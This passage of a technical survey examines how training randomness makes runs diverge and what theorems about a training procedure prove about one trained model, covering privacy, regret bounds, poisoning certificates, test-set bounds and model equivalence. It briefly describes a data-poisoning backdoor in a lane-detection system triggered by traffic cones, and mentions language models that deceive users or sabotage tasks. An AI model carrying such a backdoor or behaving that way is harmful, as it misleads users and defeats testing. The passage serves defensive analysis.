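Growth levels off once the runs are so far apart that they no longer encounter the same curvature. They then follow separate paths, and the distance between them depends on how far training moves the weights, not on the size of the original difference. Kwok and colleagues saw this in image networks trained on one dataset and then fine-tuned on another. A change of 0.001 percent near the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4 between the weights, and a change 1,000 times larger led to 40.4.

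In networks that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch, however, the distance did not grow exponentially, and the curves were nearly the same for all sizes of the initial change. They leave the reason open. The exponential phase may end too early to show up in the curves. The formula explains why tiny differences can grow but doesn't predict how far apart two runs will be at a given step.

### Changing one source of variation at a time

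Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 500 passes over the data. For each source they ran the training 100 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. They then compared the networks on 10,000 test images:

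| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Nondeterministic cuDNN operations only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

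The fourth row shows the effect of the GPU library alone. Its nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by about 0.003 percent, but after 500 passes it had the same effect as completely new starting weights.

For the last row, the researchers made training deterministic and changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next number that the format can represent. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies were 25.6 and 25.7 percent after the first pass, 30.9 and 41.3 percent after the third, and 90.0 and 90.1 percent at the end. Pairs of networks with one-bit changes still disagreed on about a tenth of the test images.

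Summers and Dinneen conclude that the amount of variation depends on the instability of training rather than on any particular source of randomness. Any change to a weight, however small, produces the full effect, so removing only some of the sources achieves little. Zhuang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a study of training tools. According to the summary in Coakley and Gundersen's *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), engineers have to control nondeterminism at every level of hardware and software or not at all, because the effects of different sources are not additive.

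The result extends to other tasks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the accuracy of 20 runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but pairs of networks disagreed on 20.7 percent of the images. Pairs of small language models disagreed on 17.3 percent of their predictions. In both cases, a one-bit change had about the same effect as all sources of nondeterminism together. On handwritten digit recognition, an easy task, pairs of networks disagreed on 0.56 percent of the images, and a one-bit change alone produced about half as much disagreement.

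Linear models are the exception. Their loss is convex, so with a suitable step size no training step enlarges a difference between runs. After a one-bit change, they stayed almost exactly on the original path and gave the same answer to every test image. Adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back. Jordan (2023) replicated the one-bit experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and found that the length of training matters too. This may help explain why the outputs of Shanmugavelu and colleagues' 1,000 citation networks, which had two layers and trained for ten passes, differed by only a few parts in a million.

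Standard deviations can hide large differences in extreme cases. According to Coakley and Gundersen, Pham and colleagues found that hardware and software effects alone could change overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 percent. A network's accuracy can fall sharply on one class while gains on other classes offset the loss.

### Early and late differences

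If a difference arises late in training, the two runs have less time to separate. To test the effect of timing, Kwok and colleagues trained a network deterministically up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the copy. They then trained both with the same batches and random choices. Without the change, the two networks stayed identical, so any divergence came from the change.

To compare the final networks θ and θ′, they computed the loss of the networks on the straight line between them, whose weights are weighted averages of the two. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two end losses:

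barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)],

where ℓ is the loss on the training data and α runs from 0 to 1. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst one between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. A barrier near zero suggests that the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. A high barrier shows that they have settled in different ones.

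In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a high barrier. The same changes had much less effect when made after 0.5 percent of training, or about 125 steps. Halfway through, only changes as large as 10 percent of the initial weights produced a barrier. Using wider, shallower networks and increasing the step size more slowly at first made early training more stable, but even together they did not remove the instability.

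Networks with different weights can behave identically, because reordering the neurons within a layer changes the file without changing what the network computes. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for the reordering that brought the two networks closest together, but the barriers remained. Although a better search might lower them, the networks' internal representations also differed, which suggests they had learned different functions.

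Summers and Dinneen found that timing mattered less. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes, the final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the randomness was present from the start. Kwok and colleagues made one small change, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue until the end. The two studies also measured different things. Networks in the same basin can still disagree on individual examples, so a zero barrier doesn't mean that two networks are interchangeable.

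The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to whether they share a basin. The fine-tuned image networks had final distances of 39.4 and 40.4, but their barriers rounded to 0.00. Kwok and colleagues generally found fine-tuning more stable than training from scratch, but longer pretraining did not always help. They fine-tuned a BERT-family language model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and on two of the five tasks the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with one billion weights, on mathematics problems, it also became less stable with longer pretraining. Two developers who fine-tune the same published model with the same recipe may therefore still end up in different basins.

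### The case that the variation is mostly harmless

Two runs might differ in test accuracy because one model is better or because it was lucky on the particular test examples. To separate these explanations, Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, each for 64 passes over the training data, changing only the seed. The mean accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

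He then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other, but they hardly did. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 percent better than average on the second, and the single best run was no better than average, so choosing a seed by its test score selects for luck.

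Jordan's explanation is that a run's errors on different images are nearly independent. Across the 60,000 runs, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7 percent did so for another. If the two events were independent, 21.97 percent of the networks would get both right. The observed share was 21.83 percent. If all errors were independent, the variance of test accuracy would be

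(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

Subtracting the predicted variance from the measured variance gives, apart from a negligible correction, an estimate of how much the networks' accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan obtained a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 on ImageNet. In these experiments, nearly all seeds produced networks with nearly the same average accuracy.

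In the same data, whether a network recognizes a difficult image depends on the run that produced it. Average accuracy stays steady because thousands of such outcomes balance out. Averaging the predictions of several networks also makes them more consistent. Summers and Dinneen reduced the disagreement on CIFAR-10 from 10.7 to 2.0 percent by combining 20 networks, which required 20 times as much training.

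Jordan found exceptions even for average accuracy. When he trained for only 4 passes, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy rose to 0.52 points. Fine-tuning was stable for the smaller of two BERT language models, at 0.21 points over 1,000 runs, but not for the larger one, at 2.08. Runs also differed more when the test data came from a different source than the training data. For ImageNet networks, the standard deviation was 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects, compared with 0.034 on photographs. With that much variation, about 50 runs would typically include two networks whose accuracy differs by more than a point on sketches, although they perform almost equally on photographs.

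### The case that equal scores hide different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. On this view, variation between runs matters because a developer can't tell from the test score which of these models a run has produced.

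Jordan's sketches illustrate underspecification, which is consistent with his main result. His argument concerns averages over data like the training data. It supports a claim such as "models from this procedure will be about 94 percent accurate on similar photographs", which hardly depends on the seed. Underspecification concerns what such an average leaves open: answers to particular inputs, accuracy for small groups, the worst case, and behaviour under new conditions.

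Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 runs, on image classification and time series forecasting. The scores often did not follow a Gaussian distribution, especially in forecasting, where unusually poor runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. Architectures with a good average score were not necessarily the most consistent. The tasks may differ because forecasters usually test a model on a later period than the one it was trained on, so the test data may differ from the training data, as Jordan's sketches did.

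Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023) studied fairness, which is closer to the harms that regulators worry about. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, they found that measures comparing a model's performance on different groups of people varied strongly between runs of the same procedure, mainly because training was volatile for under-represented groups. The order of the data was the main source of this variation, whereas in Summers and Dinneen's experiments all sources of randomness affected overall accuracy about equally.

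Part of this variation could be the test-set luck that Jordan describes, because small groups give noisy measurements. For tasks with two classes, he shows that the variance of test error between runs is roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples, even if the true quality of the models hardly changes. With an error rate of 10 percent, this gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points on 10,000 test examples and 2.2 points on 100. Luck is a less convincing explanation for another fairness result, in which Ganesh and colleagues controlled the accuracy for a group by changing the data order in a single pass, with a negligible effect on overall performance. A developer could use this to make a model fairer, but a dishonest one could use it to disadvantage a group without noticeably changing the overall accuracy.

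### Safety-relevant and rare behaviour

The experiments above mostly measure accuracy, loss and the similarity of networks, so they give little direct evidence about other safety-relevant behaviour. They don't show how often two seeds produce language models that differ in whether they refuse dangerous requests, deceive users or sabotage a task. Disagreement on a fifth of all photographs makes such differences plausible but doesn't establish them, because a behaviour that training strongly rewards could be much more stable than the classification of a difficult image.

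Retraining language models from scratch would be a more direct test, but it is expensive. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family of language models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers can use these models to study how seeds affect performance, internal representations and the course of training. Ten runs are enough to detect common differences but not rare ones. If one run in 100 produced a model with a dangerous behavior, the chance of missing it in ten runs would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. With 100 runs, the chance would still be about 37 percent.

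Rare behaviour within a single model is just as hard to see in a test score. A model that fails dangerously on one input in 100,000 loses 0.001 percentage points of accuracy, about a thirtieth of the differences in true accuracy that Jordan estimated between ordinary runs. A test set of 10,000 examples would probably include no such input.

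## What a theorem about a training procedure says about one trained model

Tests and repeated runs can miss rare behaviour. A theorem about training is attractive because it can cover runs that nobody has carried out. Its implications for one file of weights depend on which runs it covers and whether one of those runs produced the file.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives a dangerous answer to at most 1 percent of requests, and call this property P. As before, A(S, r, e) is the model that the algorithm A produces from data S, seed r and environment e. A guarantee about P can take four forms:

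| Guarantee | Statement | What follows for one model w |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | A(S, r, e) has P for all r and e | w has P if the procedure produced it |
| High probability | A(S, r, e) has P with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S and r | w has P unless its run was one of the unlucky ones |
| Average | The failure rate of A(S, r, e), averaged over S and r, is at most 1 percent | Little without further argument |
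| Given weights | w has P | w has P, whatever its origin |

With δ = 0.05, a high-probability guarantee allows up to 5 percent of runs to lack P, without identifying which ones. A finished model either has P or lacks it, but an outsider who knows nothing else about the run can reasonably be 95 percent confident that it has P. Someone who saw the loss jump halfway through training can't simply rely on that figure. It also matters which random draws the probability covers. If an unlucky dataset causes all the failures, every run on that dataset may fail, whatever the seed.

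The average failure rate across training runs can be low even if some runs produce a model that always fails. If 99 percent of runs produce a model that never fails and 1 percent produce one that always fails, the average is 1 percent. Because failure rates can't be negative, Markov's inequality implies that, with this average, at most a tenth of the runs can have a failure rate of 10 percent or more. Markov's inequality doesn't apply to the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues, because the gap whose average it bounds can be positive in some runs and negative in others, so large gaps may cancel.

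### Differential privacy

Some properties belong to the procedure in such a way that no single output can have them. The standard example is differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the usual definition. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set O of possible outputs,

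P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

Here ε limits the leakage, and δ allows a small probability of failure.

An old survey technique satisfies this definition. Each respondent flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A respondent then says yes with probability 3/4 if their true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. The probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. A completed form marked yes could also have come from someone who ignored the coin and told the truth, so nobody can tell from the form whether the survey protected its respondents.

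Two training procedures can produce identical weights w even though only one of them is private. One might ignore its data and pick w at random from a fixed list, which is perfectly private. The other might train on medical records without any protection and happen to produce the same w.

Ordinary training on a deterministic machine with a fixed, known seed can't satisfy the definition. If it produces w from D and a different model from D′, then when O contains only w, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every δ below 1. Private training methods such as DP-SGD therefore add random noise during training. The accidental variation between GPU runs can't replace this noise, because the proof depends on noise with a known distribution.

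An attack on a finished model can provide evidence against a privacy claim, for instance if the model outputs a rare personal record, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim. Sosnin and colleagues get a result more specific to one model by showing that a particular prediction would have been the same if someone had replaced up to a given number of training records. This result still depends on the other models that the same procedure would have produced from other data, not just on the weights of the finished model.

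### Regret bounds in the learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned, which roughly means that it learns and acts on its user's values. The most common guarantee for learning agents is a regret bound, a limit on the difference between the expected reward of the best possible policy and that of the agent.

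A row of slot machines, called arms, provides the simplest case. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a random reward between −1 and 1. It doesn't know in advance which arm pays best. After N rounds,

regret = N · (mean reward of the best arm) − (agent's expected total reward).

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, reviews a standard algorithm that always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. For K arms, its regret is at most

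8 · √(K · N · ln N) + 3K.

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this allows a loss of about 0.34 per round. With a million rounds it allows only 0.042, so the agent must have learned which arm is better, unless the two are almost equally good.

The bound holds for every set of reward distributions, but only on average over the rewards. An individual agent can be unlucky and lose much more. The bound therefore combines two of the forms in the table, "for every environment" and an average within each environment. "Environment" here means the world the agent acts in, not the hardware.

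Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, explains why the outer "for every" matters. An agent that is optimal on average over many possible universes may do badly in a particular one, and people live in only one. She therefore asks for frequentist guarantees, under which the agent approaches optimal behaviour in any environment that meets the stated assumptions. Users of a trained model are in a similar position, since their model comes from only one of many possible training runs.

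Kosoy's own theorems differ in their exact form. Her *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that might fall into traps, situations from which they can never recover. If one action leads to a trap in one environment and the opposite action leads to a trap in another, no algorithm can guarantee good behaviour in both. Her agent may therefore hand a decision to an advisor. The main theorem bounds the agent's regret averaged over N possible environments. Because regret is never negative, the regret in any single environment is at most N times this average. If the average over 100 environments is 0.001, the regret in each is at most 0.1. A separate inequality limits the probability that the agent asks for help more than a given number of times.

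The 2024 thesis deals with environments that the agent can describe only partly. Each arm has a set of possible reward distributions, and an adversary chooses among them in every round. Kosoy measures regret against the value that the best arm guarantees in the worst case, and her bound holds for every choice the adversary could make. A theorem about training could treat rounding and scheduling as the adversary's choices, and average over the seed for each possible behaviour of the machine.

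All these results concern an agent that keeps learning while it acts. The policy in the theorem is the entire learning algorithm, and the bound applies to a sum over all rounds. If a developer stops the learning and releases the current weights, the bound doesn't by itself limit how those weights behave afterwards.

### The argument from theorem to model

To apply a theorem about training to one particular file, a developer needs four premises:

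1. The theorem holds for the idealized procedure.
2. The code refines that procedure, so it does nothing the procedure doesn't permit.
3. This model came from that code and from the stated data and settings.
4. Nobody selected this run after seeing how it turned out.

The first three premises are enough for an every-run guarantee, because if all possible outputs have P, whichever one is selected has it too. High-probability and average guarantees also need the fourth premise, because they describe a typical run rather than a chosen one.

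### The theorem and its assumptions

A published theorem may be wrong, assume conditions that a real network doesn't meet, or prove less than readers think. Certigrad, the training system that Selsam and colleagues verified in Lean, illustrates all three risks.

Its developers took standard facts of mathematics as axioms, and at first they left out some of the necessary conditions. One false axiom can make a proof worthless. As Selsam and colleagues point out, the rule that x/x = 1 for every x, including zero, leads to

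0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1,

and from 0 = 1 one can prove anything. When they repaired their axioms, their theorem turned out to need two further conditions, although the program itself didn't have to change. They then wrote a tool that tries to prove all the conditions for a specific network, and used it on the one they trained.

The final theorem guarantees that the gradient is correct on average, but it doesn't cover the outcome of training. If the true gradient is 2, a program that returns 0 half the time and 4 the other half satisfies the theorem, and training with such gradients may still produce a poor model.

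In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy defends formal proof on the grounds that a checked theorem at least lists its assumptions. She writes that a proof doesn't give absolute confidence, but it reduces the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions. She considers this much better than relying on a series of heuristic steps, each of which may be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption. Her argument is convincing for errors in the mathematics, but someone still has to check the assumptions against the actual training run.

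### Refinement when the order of additions is open

A program refines a specification if the specification permits everything the program can do. Anything true of all permitted results is then true of the program's results. Selsam and colleagues used the simplest kind of refinement. They first verified a slow program that computed the gradient for one parameter at a time. They then wrote a faster version that handled several parameters together and reused intermediate results, and proved the two equivalent. While attempting the proof, they found two mistakes in the faster version.

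This equivalence proof assumes exact arithmetic. A specification in real numbers allows only one result for each sum, so code that rounds doesn't refine it, however small the errors.

A looser specification can solve this by requiring the program to add the numbers and round after each addition, while leaving the order open. In the earlier example, which adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 with three significant digits, the total is 1000 or 1010 depending on the order, and the exact sum is 1012. A theorem now has to hold for both totals, so it can state that the total is within 12 of the exact sum, but not that it is more than 1005. Relying on the total being more than 1005 is unsafe even if every run so far has returned 1010, because another GPU or library version may add the numbers in an order that gives 1000.

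Nobody can check the orders one by one, since ten numbers already allow more than 34 million ways of grouping the additions. A proof can use the worst-case rounding bound instead, which covers all of them. The training step then becomes

W(t+1) = U(W(t), batch, settings) + q(t),

where q(t) may be any error of size at most r, and the theorem must hold for every possible sequence of errors.

Such a theorem may be too weak for deep networks. If no training step enlarges differences in the weights, as with a convex loss and a suitable step size, rounding errors move the weights by at most r · t after t steps, which is usually harmless. But if training steps can enlarge differences, rounding errors can grow exponentially, as in the earlier examples, and the bound eventually allows many very different models.

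The objection is strongest when a proof requires the weights to stay near their ideal values, but some proofs don't require this. If the last step of a procedure limits every weight to the range from −1 to 1, all its outputs fall in that range, regardless of earlier rounding. A procedure can also end by checking the finished weights and releasing the model only if they pass, so every released model passes the check even if the earlier steps were chaotic.

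Theorems about privacy and averages need more care, because a specification that leaves the order open permits any rule for choosing it. Suppose the specification allows a program to return either 1000 or 1010, and the program returns 1010 exactly when a certain person's record is in the data. The program refines the specification, but its output reveals whether the record is there. A privacy theorem must therefore hold for every rule the machine could use to choose the order, including rules that depend on the data. A theorem about an average may likewise be correct if the order is random but wrong if the machine always picks the same one.

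In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a range of options, from formally verifying the guarantees on the production code to using an algorithm only loosely based on the theory and arguing convincingly that the differences don't matter. She compares the problem to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. The looser option is more realistic for large models today, but its conclusion is only as strong as the informal argument.

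### Bounding all the weights that training can reach

Another way to cover many possible runs is to compute a region that contains all their results. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced such a method for attacks in which someone changes a limited number of training examples. Sosnin and colleagues extended it to the removal and replacement of data. They look for a set Θ of weights such that

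M(D′) ∈ Θ for every permitted dataset D′,

where M is the training procedure. If every set of weights in Θ has P, then so does every model that the procedure could produce from a permitted dataset. Nobody has to train on each of those datasets.

In the simplest version, the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of a single number. At every step it computes the smallest and largest gradient that any permitted data and any weights within the limits could give, and moves the limits accordingly. In the earlier example, the network has a single weight w, which starts at 1. The input is 2, the correct answer is 3, and the step size is 0.1. If an attacker may change the answer to any number between 2.9 and 3.1, w lies between 1.36 and 1.44 after one step. After the second step, the method gives a range from 1.368 to 1.592.

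This range is certain to contain the result, but it's wider than necessary. The weights that training can reach after two steps lie between 1.432 and 1.528. The method treats the weight and its gradient as if each could take its worst value independently, although a larger weight has a larger gradient, so training reduces it more. The error accumulates over the steps, and after ten of them the reachable range is 0.1 wide, while the computed range is about 36 wide.

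Sosnin and colleagues therefore also consider more complicated regions that record how the weights depend on one another. These give tighter limits, but the most precise version requires solving NP-hard optimization problems, for which no efficient general method is known. If the region becomes too large, the method fails to prove the property, but it never certifies a property that some reachable model lacks.

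The guarantee covers every permitted dataset, but not every training run. Sosnin and colleagues note that their certificates are valid only if the data order, starting weights and training settings stay the same. They also write the trained model as M(D), with one result for each dataset, which excludes machines that return different bits each time. The same construction would cover rounding if each step also widened the limits by the largest possible rounding error, but this would further enlarge a region that already tends to grow too fast.

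### The origin of the model

Even if a theorem and the training code it describes are both free of errors, the theorem doesn't apply to weights produced some other way. The trainer may have used other data, skipped steps or bought the weights from a competitor. As in the unlearning example, inspecting the weights may not be enough to detect this.

Proof-of-learning, exact replay, cryptographic proofs and attested hardware can all provide evidence of where the weights came from, and later sections examine each. How much evidence is needed depends on the guarantee. For an every-run guarantee, it's enough that some permitted run produces exactly these weights. The conclusion holds even if the trainer lies about the order of the additions, as long as a permitted order would produce the same weights. A high-probability guarantee also requires the trainer to have drawn the seed at random in the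 way the theorem assumes. If someone later compresses or converts the file, the theorem may not cover the new version.

### Selection among runs

Suppose a theorem guarantees P with probability 0.95, so δ = 0.05. A developer trains 20 models with independent seeds and releases one. If each run fails with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of the 20 lacks P is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the developer picks the released model at random from the 20, it still has a 5 percent chance of lacking P, but the chance rises to 64 percent if the developer deliberately looks for a model without P. The theorem is true in both cases, and all 20 models came from the verified procedure.

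Selection can do harm even when the developer doesn't intend it. If models that break a safety rule also score slightly higher on a benchmark, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 20 runs will tend to pick one that breaks the rule. Going back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss looks bad is also selection, even if the developer describes the result as a single run.

A reader who knows the number of runs can correct for this. The chance that at least one of k runs fails is at most k · δ, even if the runs aren't independent. To keep the total at 5 percent for 20 runs, the theorem has to hold with δ = 0.0025. The smaller δ often weakens the bound only a little, because many bounds depend on δ only through ln(1/δ), which rises from about 3 to about 6. But outsiders can rarely make this correction, because they don't know how many runs the developer discarded.

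Fixing the seed publicly before training addresses this problem. The developer publishes a hash of the code, data and settings, then trains once with a seed from a public source outside the developer's control, such as a lottery draw. A developer who chose the seed could secretly try a thousand before announcing one, and a developer who could still change the data after learning the seed could search through datasets instead. If training fails for technical reasons, the developer has to publish a new hash and wait for a new seed, so the public record shows the number of attempts.

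Announcing the seed works only if the seed determines the model, which it usually doesn't with ordinary GPU software. A developer could train 20 times with the announced seed, get 20 different models and choose among them. Either the training has to be deterministic or the guarantee has to hold for every environment, including one the developer picked.

A public seed also conflicts with differential privacy. Anyone who knows the seed can recompute the noise meant to hide individual records, so training is effectively deterministic and can't be private. The developer can instead commit to a secret number by publishing its hash, then combine the secret with the later public draw to form the seed. Outsiders then need another way to confirm that training used this seed, such as a trusted auditor or a cryptographic proof.

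### Guarantees about the weights themselves

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by proving something about the finished file. Suppose n test cases come independently from the same source as the inputs the model will meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the model's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than a given margin:

P(measured accuracy > true accuracy + margin) ≤ exp(−2 · n · margin²).

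Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for the margin gives

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For 10,000 test cases and 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the margin is about 1.52 percentage points. If a model answers 94 percent of the cases correctly, one can be 99 percent confident that its true accuracy is above 92.4 percent. The calculation doesn't use the seed, the hardware, the number of weights or the training data.

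The probability comes from the draw of the test cases, not from training, so the test cases must be independent of the weights. If the model trained on them, or if the developer adjusted it until it passed, the formula doesn't apply. A simple precaution is to publish a hash of the weights before collecting the test cases. If a developer fixes k models before the test and keeps the best, replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ) corrects for the choice. The margin rises to 1.9 points for 20 models and 2.4 points for 1,000.

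Bagnall and Stewart, in *Certifying the True Error*, had a computer check guarantees of this kind. Their system, MLCert, contains the statistical theorems in Coq, a proof-checking language similar to Lean. They trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits with TensorFlow, a standard training library, and imported the weights into Coq. The networks had the same design, but one stored most of its weights in 2 bits each and the other used 16. For each network they proved one bound from 40,000 test images and another from the 240,000 training images, both with a failure probability of one in a billion:

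| Network | Accuracy on training images | Guaranteed accuracy from training images | Accuracy on test images | Guaranteed accuracy from test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit weights | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16-bit weights | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

The test-set bound is Hoeffding's inequality. Its margin is 1.6 points for both networks because it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

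The bound computed from the training images must account for the network having been trained on them, so it covers every possible setting of the weights at once. A network whose weights take up b bits has at most 2^b settings. With n training images, the probability that any setting's performance on them exceeds its expected performance on new images from the same source by more than the margin is at most 2^b · exp(−2 · n · margin²). The bound therefore holds however the weights were chosen, and Bagnall and Stewart assume nothing about TensorFlow. Rounding order, software bugs and selection among 20 runs make no difference, provided that the training images are independent draws from the source.

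This generality makes the bound loose. The 16-bit network takes up 127,104 bits, which raises the margin to 43 points. For a model like Open-1B, with 1.61 billion weights at 16 bits each, the margin would stay above 100 points until the training data contained about 9 billion independent examples. Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2026) formalized a more flexible approach in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, so it can give useful bounds even for classes with infinitely many members.

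*Bound to Disagree* (2026) combines a theorem about one model with a test of another. Its starting point is a surrogate, a second model for which the theory provides a tight bound. In the simplest case, whenever the model of interest is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore,

error of the model ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

If the theory limits the surrogate's error to 5 percent and the surrogate disagrees with the model of interest on at most 3 percent of inputs, the model of interest has an error of at most 8 percent. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so unlabelled data is enough. Developers don't have to change the model or its training.

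### What these bounds leave out

Guarantees about weights still depend on the software that runs the model. George and colleagues give examples of small mismatches between the certified computation and the intended one, such as a different convention for padding the input or a different attention mask (the rule for which parts of the input a language model may use). In MLCert, the proof covers the statistical inequality, but an unverified script counts the correct answers.

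Test-set bounds are also weak for rare failures. If a model passes all 10,000 test cases, its failure rate is below about 1 in 2,200 with 99 percent confidence. (This bound comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01 for the failure rate p, which is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality when there are no failures.) To show at the same confidence that a model fails on fewer than one input in 100,000, a developer would need about 460,000 fresh cases with no failures. At that rate, a service that answers a hundred million requests a day could still have up to 1,000 failures daily.

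The bounds also apply only when the inputs in use resemble the test cases, so they don't cover a new group of users or people who search for inputs that make the model fail. Sosnin and colleagues describe a backdoor in a lane-detection system, where an attacker manipulates the training data so that the system misreads lane markings whenever a traffic cone is in view. A test set without traffic cones doesn't reveal the backdoor, and only the attacker knows that cones are the trigger. Bounds on the reachable weights can help if the region they define is small enough to prove anything, because they cover every dataset that an attacker with limited access could have created.

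## When two models count as the same for a proof

Developers rarely deploy the exact file that training produced. They convert it to another format, round its weights to save memory or fine-tune it, and then run it on whatever hardware is available. Whether a proof about the original weights also covers the deployed model depends on the property proved and how closely the two models match.

### Five relations between models

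Two models can be the same in at least five senses, listed here roughly from the strictest to the loosest:

- Identical files: the files have the same bytes, and therefore the same hash.
- Identical weight values: the files hold the same numbers for the same network design, but may store them differently.
- Identical function: the networks give the same output for every possible input.
- Weights within a tolerance: the distance between the two sets of weights is at most a chosen number.
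- Matching behaviour on a test set: the networks give the same answers to a fixed list of inputs.

Identical files imply all the other relations, and identical values imply the last three. Those three are only approximately ordered, because two networks can compute the same function with weights that are far apart, and two networks with nearby weights can make different predictions on the same test input.

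People who argue about openness in AI already disagree about how closely a rebuilt model must match the original. Hatta contrasts the Open Source AI Definition, which asks developers to disclose enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, with the reproducible-builds movement in ordinary software, which wants anyone to be able to rebuild the same file bit for bit. A computer can check whether two files are identical, but the definition leaves open whether similar test scores are enough to make two systems substantially equivalent.

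Users probably care most about whether two models compute the same function, but this is hard to establish. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) considers ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. The paper proves that even the looser task of showing that the outputs of two such networks always stay within a distance ε of each other is coNP-complete. A single input that puts the outputs further apart than ε refutes the claim, but nobody knows an efficient general method for proving it.

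### Five hard cases

The relations give different verdicts on common changes to a model. In this table, "same function" refers to exact arithmetic:

| Change | Same file | Same values | Same function | Within a small tolerance | Same test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless conversion to another format | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the arithmetic stays the same |
| Reordered neurons | No | No | Yes | Usually not | Not always |
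| Rounding to fewer bits | No | No | Rarely | Depends on the tolerance | Not always |
| Light fine-tune | No | No | Rarely | Depends on the tolerance | Not always |
| Same weights, different kernels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |

Converting weights from bfloat16 to float32 loses nothing, because float32 can represent every bfloat16 number. The reverse conversion usually changes the values. Even after a lossless conversion, the new file has a different hash, so someone has to record the link between the two files. For compressed datasets, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests listing the compressed original as an ingredient in the signed record of the uncompressed file. A developer could treat converted weights the same way, or publish a hash of the weight values in a fixed order and number format.

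Reordering neurons changes the weights a lot but doesn't change the function. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes 5 · max(0, x) + 1 · max(0, −x). Swapping the neurons gives 1 · max(0, −x) + 5 · max(0, x), which is the same function. But the list of weights changes from (1, −1, 5, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 5), a distance of about 6.3, so a checker that compares weights would reject the reordered network. A layer of 100 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, so the checker can't try them all.

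Even the equality of the two functions holds only in exact arithmetic, because reordering the neurons also reorders the sums in the next layer.

Rounding a model's weights to fewer bits changes both the weights and the function the model computes. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the new 4-bit format has 16 evenly spaced values, a weight can move by up to 0.067. A light fine-tune may move the weights by a similar distance or less, but it can do more harm because it moves them in directions chosen to change certain answers, which rounding does not. The distance between two sets of weights therefore isn't enough to show whether the model was rounded or fine-tuned.

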